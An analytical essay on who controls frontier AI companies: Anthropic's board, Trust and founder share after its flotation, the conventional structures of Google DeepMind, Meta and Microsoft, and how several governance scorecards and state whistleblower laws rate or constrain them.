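The Trust elects four of the seven directors. In October, Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, held three of those seats, and Kreps had left the fourth. The general vote fills the other three seats, then held by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Before the company went public, investors with voting preferred stock elected Razavi separately. The founders, with 50.1%, now decide all three elections, so investors have lost their reserved seat.

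This largely answers the question of who controls the votes, which Stein-Perlman called a crucial open question in 2024. His specific fear about Amazon and Google looks much weaker. They owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the flotation, according to Zinner, but their Class N stock gives them no vote on general matters. The stock converts to Class A if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyers would still only share in the 49.9%.

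Investors without votes can still have influence. Google and several other suppliers of chips or computing capacity bought shares alongside the public offering, and Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Weiss warned that OpenAI's directors depend on whoever controls the money and computing power, and that warning also applies to Anthropic. There is no evidence so far that a supplier has used its contracts to put pressure on Anthropic.

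The founders have gained the most formal power. If most of them cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and the founders can give it up ten years after the company goes public. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces their personal interest in profit but does not make them easier to overrule if they are wrong about safety.

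They may also be able to influence one of the Trust's four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the four directors has "designated" status. If the Trust nominates somebody for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and let Anthropic's employees vote on the decision. The Trust can fill only three seats without this risk, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

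Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board. An employee vote could be a useful check on trustees who behaved badly, but it might work less well in a dispute with the chief executive, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023.

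The new documents also help clarify how the Trust could end. In early October, loops found nothing in the certificate then in force that let stockholders override the Trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. According to 凤凰网, the Trust continues after the flotation until holders of 85% of the ordinary stock vote to end it, or until the Trust chooses to withdraw with the board's approval.

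The 85% threshold matches the figure Stein-Perlman found in 2024, but its effect depends on whether the founders' special share counts toward it. If it does, the other stockholders have only 49.9% of the votes and cannot end the Trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9% of the total vote, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If only Class A stock counts, the special share gives the founders no advantage.

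The filings do not explain why the Trust took so long to elect Kreps or how it chose him. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that loops points out might restrict whom the Trust can elect.

It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both holders of Trust seats. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has written authority to halt a release. To stop one at Anthropic, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace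 them. Replacing the designated director could require winning a vote among the staff who built the model.

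## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta as conventional corporations

The other three companies that Stein-Perlman graded have nothing like the Trust or OpenAI's nonprofit. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary, publicly traded for-profit corporations. None of them has a legal duty to weigh safety against profit, directors elected by a body with no financial stake, or a cap on shareholders' returns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute described OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures at length, but its entire entry for Google DeepMind was "Part of Google, a public for-profit company".

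Most directors at Alphabet and Meta are independent as stock exchanges define the term, meaning that they have no close ties to management. This is a narrower sense of independence than the category was meant to measure, because these directors still answer to shareholders, who usually want profit.

### Google DeepMind

In 2024, Google DeepMind had two internal safety councils, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the company's leaders, met regularly and made recommendations about developing and releasing models. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, worked on extreme risks from future systems.

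Stein-Perlman could not tell from outside whether these councils, or similar bodies at Google such as the Advanced Technology Review Council, made anything safer. He asked DeepMind what each was responsible for, what powers it had, and whether any oversight body had an explicit mandate to prevent extreme risks, beyond the general statements on DeepMind's "About" page and in Google's published principles. His impression was that Google could do whatever it wanted with DeepMind in a serious dispute, because DeepMind's leaders had "no hard power". He invited the company to correct him, but it did not reply.

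Some evidence supports his impression. The Future of Life Institute, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that DeepMind tried to secure more independence from Google in 2021 and failed. Google could evidently refuse, but this does not show that it has ever overruled DeepMind on safety.

Google's managers answer to Alphabet's shareholders. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 51.3% of the shareholder votes through a special class of stock, according to a 2017 figure that the Future of Life Institute still used in 2024. With a majority, they could support a costly delay for safety even if every other shareholder objected, but nothing in Alphabet's structure obliges them to.

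### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has even more control. He held 61.1% of the votes in 2023, and shareholder proposals need a simple majority to pass, so he could defeat any of them alone. Proposals to change this voting structure have failed every year since 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on Meta's board, so he can ignore pressure from investors, which is much of what a public benefit corporation is supposed to let directors do. The board cannot easily restrain him either, so whether Meta would give up profit for safety depends largely on his judgement.

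In 2024, the Future of Life Institute found no information about any internal body at Meta that reviewed decisions on advanced AI. Meta's Oversight Board appeared to deal only with social media. Stein-Perlman asked Meta whether any level of risk would make it stop releasing model weights, the numbers that let outsiders run and modify a model.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its board can more realistically dismiss the chief executive. Its main published safeguard for very capable models in 2024 was a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, in which it was also a large investor. This safety board had to approve either company's release of any model whose capabilities passed a certain threshold.

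Stein-Perlman wanted to know how Microsoft measured capabilities, where the thresholds were, how the review worked and whether the company would share documents from it. The Future of Life Institute found no details of how the board operated, but it did find that Microsoft had admitted to running a trial deployment of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, without waiting for the board's permission.

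### Did the category favour unusual legal forms?

Hendrycks thought the category rewarded public benefit corporations and nonprofits too heavily and overlooked the constraints inside larger, older companies. He argued that leaders at Microsoft or Google cannot make decisions alone as easily as start-up leaders can. He thought their chief executives were easier to fire than OpenAI's. He also believed that Anthropic's founders had chosen all of its directors, unlike the founders of Microsoft and Google.

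The argument fits Microsoft best. It is weaker for Google, where two founders hold most of the votes and can choose the whole board. Hendrycks himself treated Meta differently. He thought Zuckerberg's control made it unlikely that a shareholder could successfully sue him for neglecting profit, so a PBC's protection from such lawsuits might add little. But the same control makes Meta a large company with few constraints on its leader.

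Big companies have lawyers, compliance staff and committees mainly to avoid lawsuits, fines and embarrassment. These staff and committees may well delay a dangerous release, because many dangerous products are also legal risks. They have less reason to object to a lawful, popular product that adds to a risk to everybody. In the GPT-4 trial, Microsoft had a formal approval step and did not wait for it, which is a small piece of evidence against relying on process at all.

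Linch, who had called OpenAI and Anthropic the least-bad options on the site's scores, made a different argument, that Google DeepMind's staff have less to gain from rushing than staff at a company that does only AI. They own Alphabet stock, and most of the variation in its price would not come from AI, "at least in the short term". If AI accounts for a tenth of a company's value and that part doubles, the company's shares rise by 10%, whereas shares in a company that does only AI would double.

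There is good reason to think that a conventional corporation can weaken the profit motive without a cap on profits when AI is a small part of its business. But the effect shrinks as AI's share of the business grows, and a company with other products may hurry to protect them from AI competitors. Linch distinguished between large companies, mentioning Meta's alleged "scorched Earth" strategy to turn language models into a cheap commodity.

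Hendrycks's own reading of the weights limits his objection. If half of the points were for whistleblower policies and not using non-disparagement agreements, a conventional corporation with excellent staff protections could earn half of the points, while a PBC or nonprofit that treated its staff badly could earn no more than half.

Later evidence suggests that ordinary corporations can do well on staff protections. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored whistleblowing policies out of ten on 29 points, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. But Google's policy is not public, and many of the details came from its answers to a survey. A grader using only public information, as Stein-Perlman did, might have scored it much lower. The index did not rate Microsoft, but its methodology describes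 the company as unusually open about its whistleblowing system.

Meta's conduct has been worse than its policy. The US National Labor Relations Board found that its severance agreements unlawfully restricted former staff, a ruling Meta disputed. Meta later used such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta would deserve to lose points for this whatever its corporate structure.

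A preference for PBCs also cannot explain why Microsoft and Meta did so badly on the later scorecard, which no longer had an internal governance category. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% overall and Microsoft 3%, and Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI.

### Other graders

Other organisations have graded the governance of most of these companies, with different methods:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2024 | Risk governance, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
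|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 48% | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | D+ | 38% | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 16% | 12% | C- |
| Meta | D- | 15% | 15% | D+ |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | 25% | Not rated |

For the December 2024 grades, the Future of Life Institute gave a panel of academics and non-profit leaders evidence on ten topics, including legal structure, the board, internal review, non-disparagement agreements and military work. At least four reviewers graded each category, weighting the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel shared some of Stein-Perlman's assumptions. It praised Anthropic's structure and thought that being part of Alphabet limited DeepMind's freedom to put safety first. Yet DeepMind averaged 1.68 on a scale where a C is worth 2, slightly above OpenAI's 1.43. Reviewers liked OpenAI's original nonprofit structure but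 worried about the disbanding of its safety teams and its plans to change that structure.

The summer 2026 grades used only four indicators, one on legal structure and three on whistleblowing. Reviewers again chose their own weights. The Future of Life Institute told them that PBC status and profit caps could create "legally binding constraints" on short-term financial pressure, which is close to the assumption that Hendrycks rejected. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had also cited Anthropic's PBC structure as a sign of the company's commitment to governance.

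All four companies have better grades in 2026 than in 2024, but the indicators changed, so this is weak evidence that their governance improved. Meta's recent grade would probably have been higher if the company had not enforced a non-disparagement agreement in the Wynn-Williams case, which reviewers said had lowered the grade.

The July 2025 percentages are a better test of Hendrycks's objection because the rating had no criterion for legal form. The Future of Life Institute published the rating, using the same criteria as SaferAI, a non-profit that applies risk management from older industries to AI. Companies earned credit for conventional controls, including the risk officer and internal audit that Hendrycks wanted. Decision-making counted for 25% of the score, advice to management, audit and oversight for 20% each, and culture and transparency for the rest.

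Half of the marks for oversight were for governing bodies outside the board, so unusual structures could still earn points there, and Anthropic received 75%. But without oversight, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Anthropic still scores about 47% and OpenAI 36%, compared with 18% for Meta and 14% for Google DeepMind. The start-ups therefore led even on the controls that large companies might be expected to do best. DeepMind received 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk but nothing for having people who could challenge management's decisions, which was close to Stein-Perlman's worry about the councils.

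No company did well overall in SaferAI's ratings that month. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025).

SaferAI's researchers later scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These policies explain how a company will identify and control severe risks from its models. Microsoft scored 25% for risk governance, above the median of 20% and well above Google DeepMind and Meta.

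Microsoft did best on the kind of control Hendrycks had in mind. It had the highest score of the 12 for internal audit (50%) and for naming the executives responsible for risks (75%). It received only 25% for its Chief Responsible AI Officer, because the framework did not clearly define the job, and nothing for a management risk committee. Hendrycks was right that a scorecard without these criteria would miss some of Microsoft's strengths, but those strengths were not enough to put it ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

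Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good internal practices but thin documents could score below one with weaker practices and better documents. This limitation is serious here because Hendrycks was talking about constraints inside large companies, and many of those constraints would never appear in an AI safety framework. Their assessment also uses the same criteria as the July 2025 rating, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

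### Internal controls in 2026

Google DeepMind has still not said who can stop a release, more than two years after Stein-Perlman asked about the powers of its review councils. An earlier version of its safety framework named these councils, which would review and approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. Under the April 2026 version, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the framework does not identify the decision-maker. It also describes no executive risk officer, audit function or board committee for these risks.

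Meta is clearer about who decides. Under its April 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer must approve a model before release. The Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests or safeguards, but works under the Chief AI Officer. The board oversees compliance in general, but the framework does not specify whether the board can block a release. Meta was also developing a procedure for staff to report catastrophic risks, anonymously if they wished. The reports would go to an internal governance function and to both executives, so an employee's objection to a release would reach the person who approves releases.

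Staff who report risks now depend less on company policy than they did in 2024. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who made the report. These duties apply whether the developer is a PBC, a nonprofit or an ordinary corporation. They strengthen Hendrycks's earlier point about California's whistleblower protections.

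According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent third-party audit each year of their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. A framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. This could be a substantial change for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose frameworks describe no audit of any kind. The institute's reviewers cautioned that such laws would matter only if rigorously enforced.
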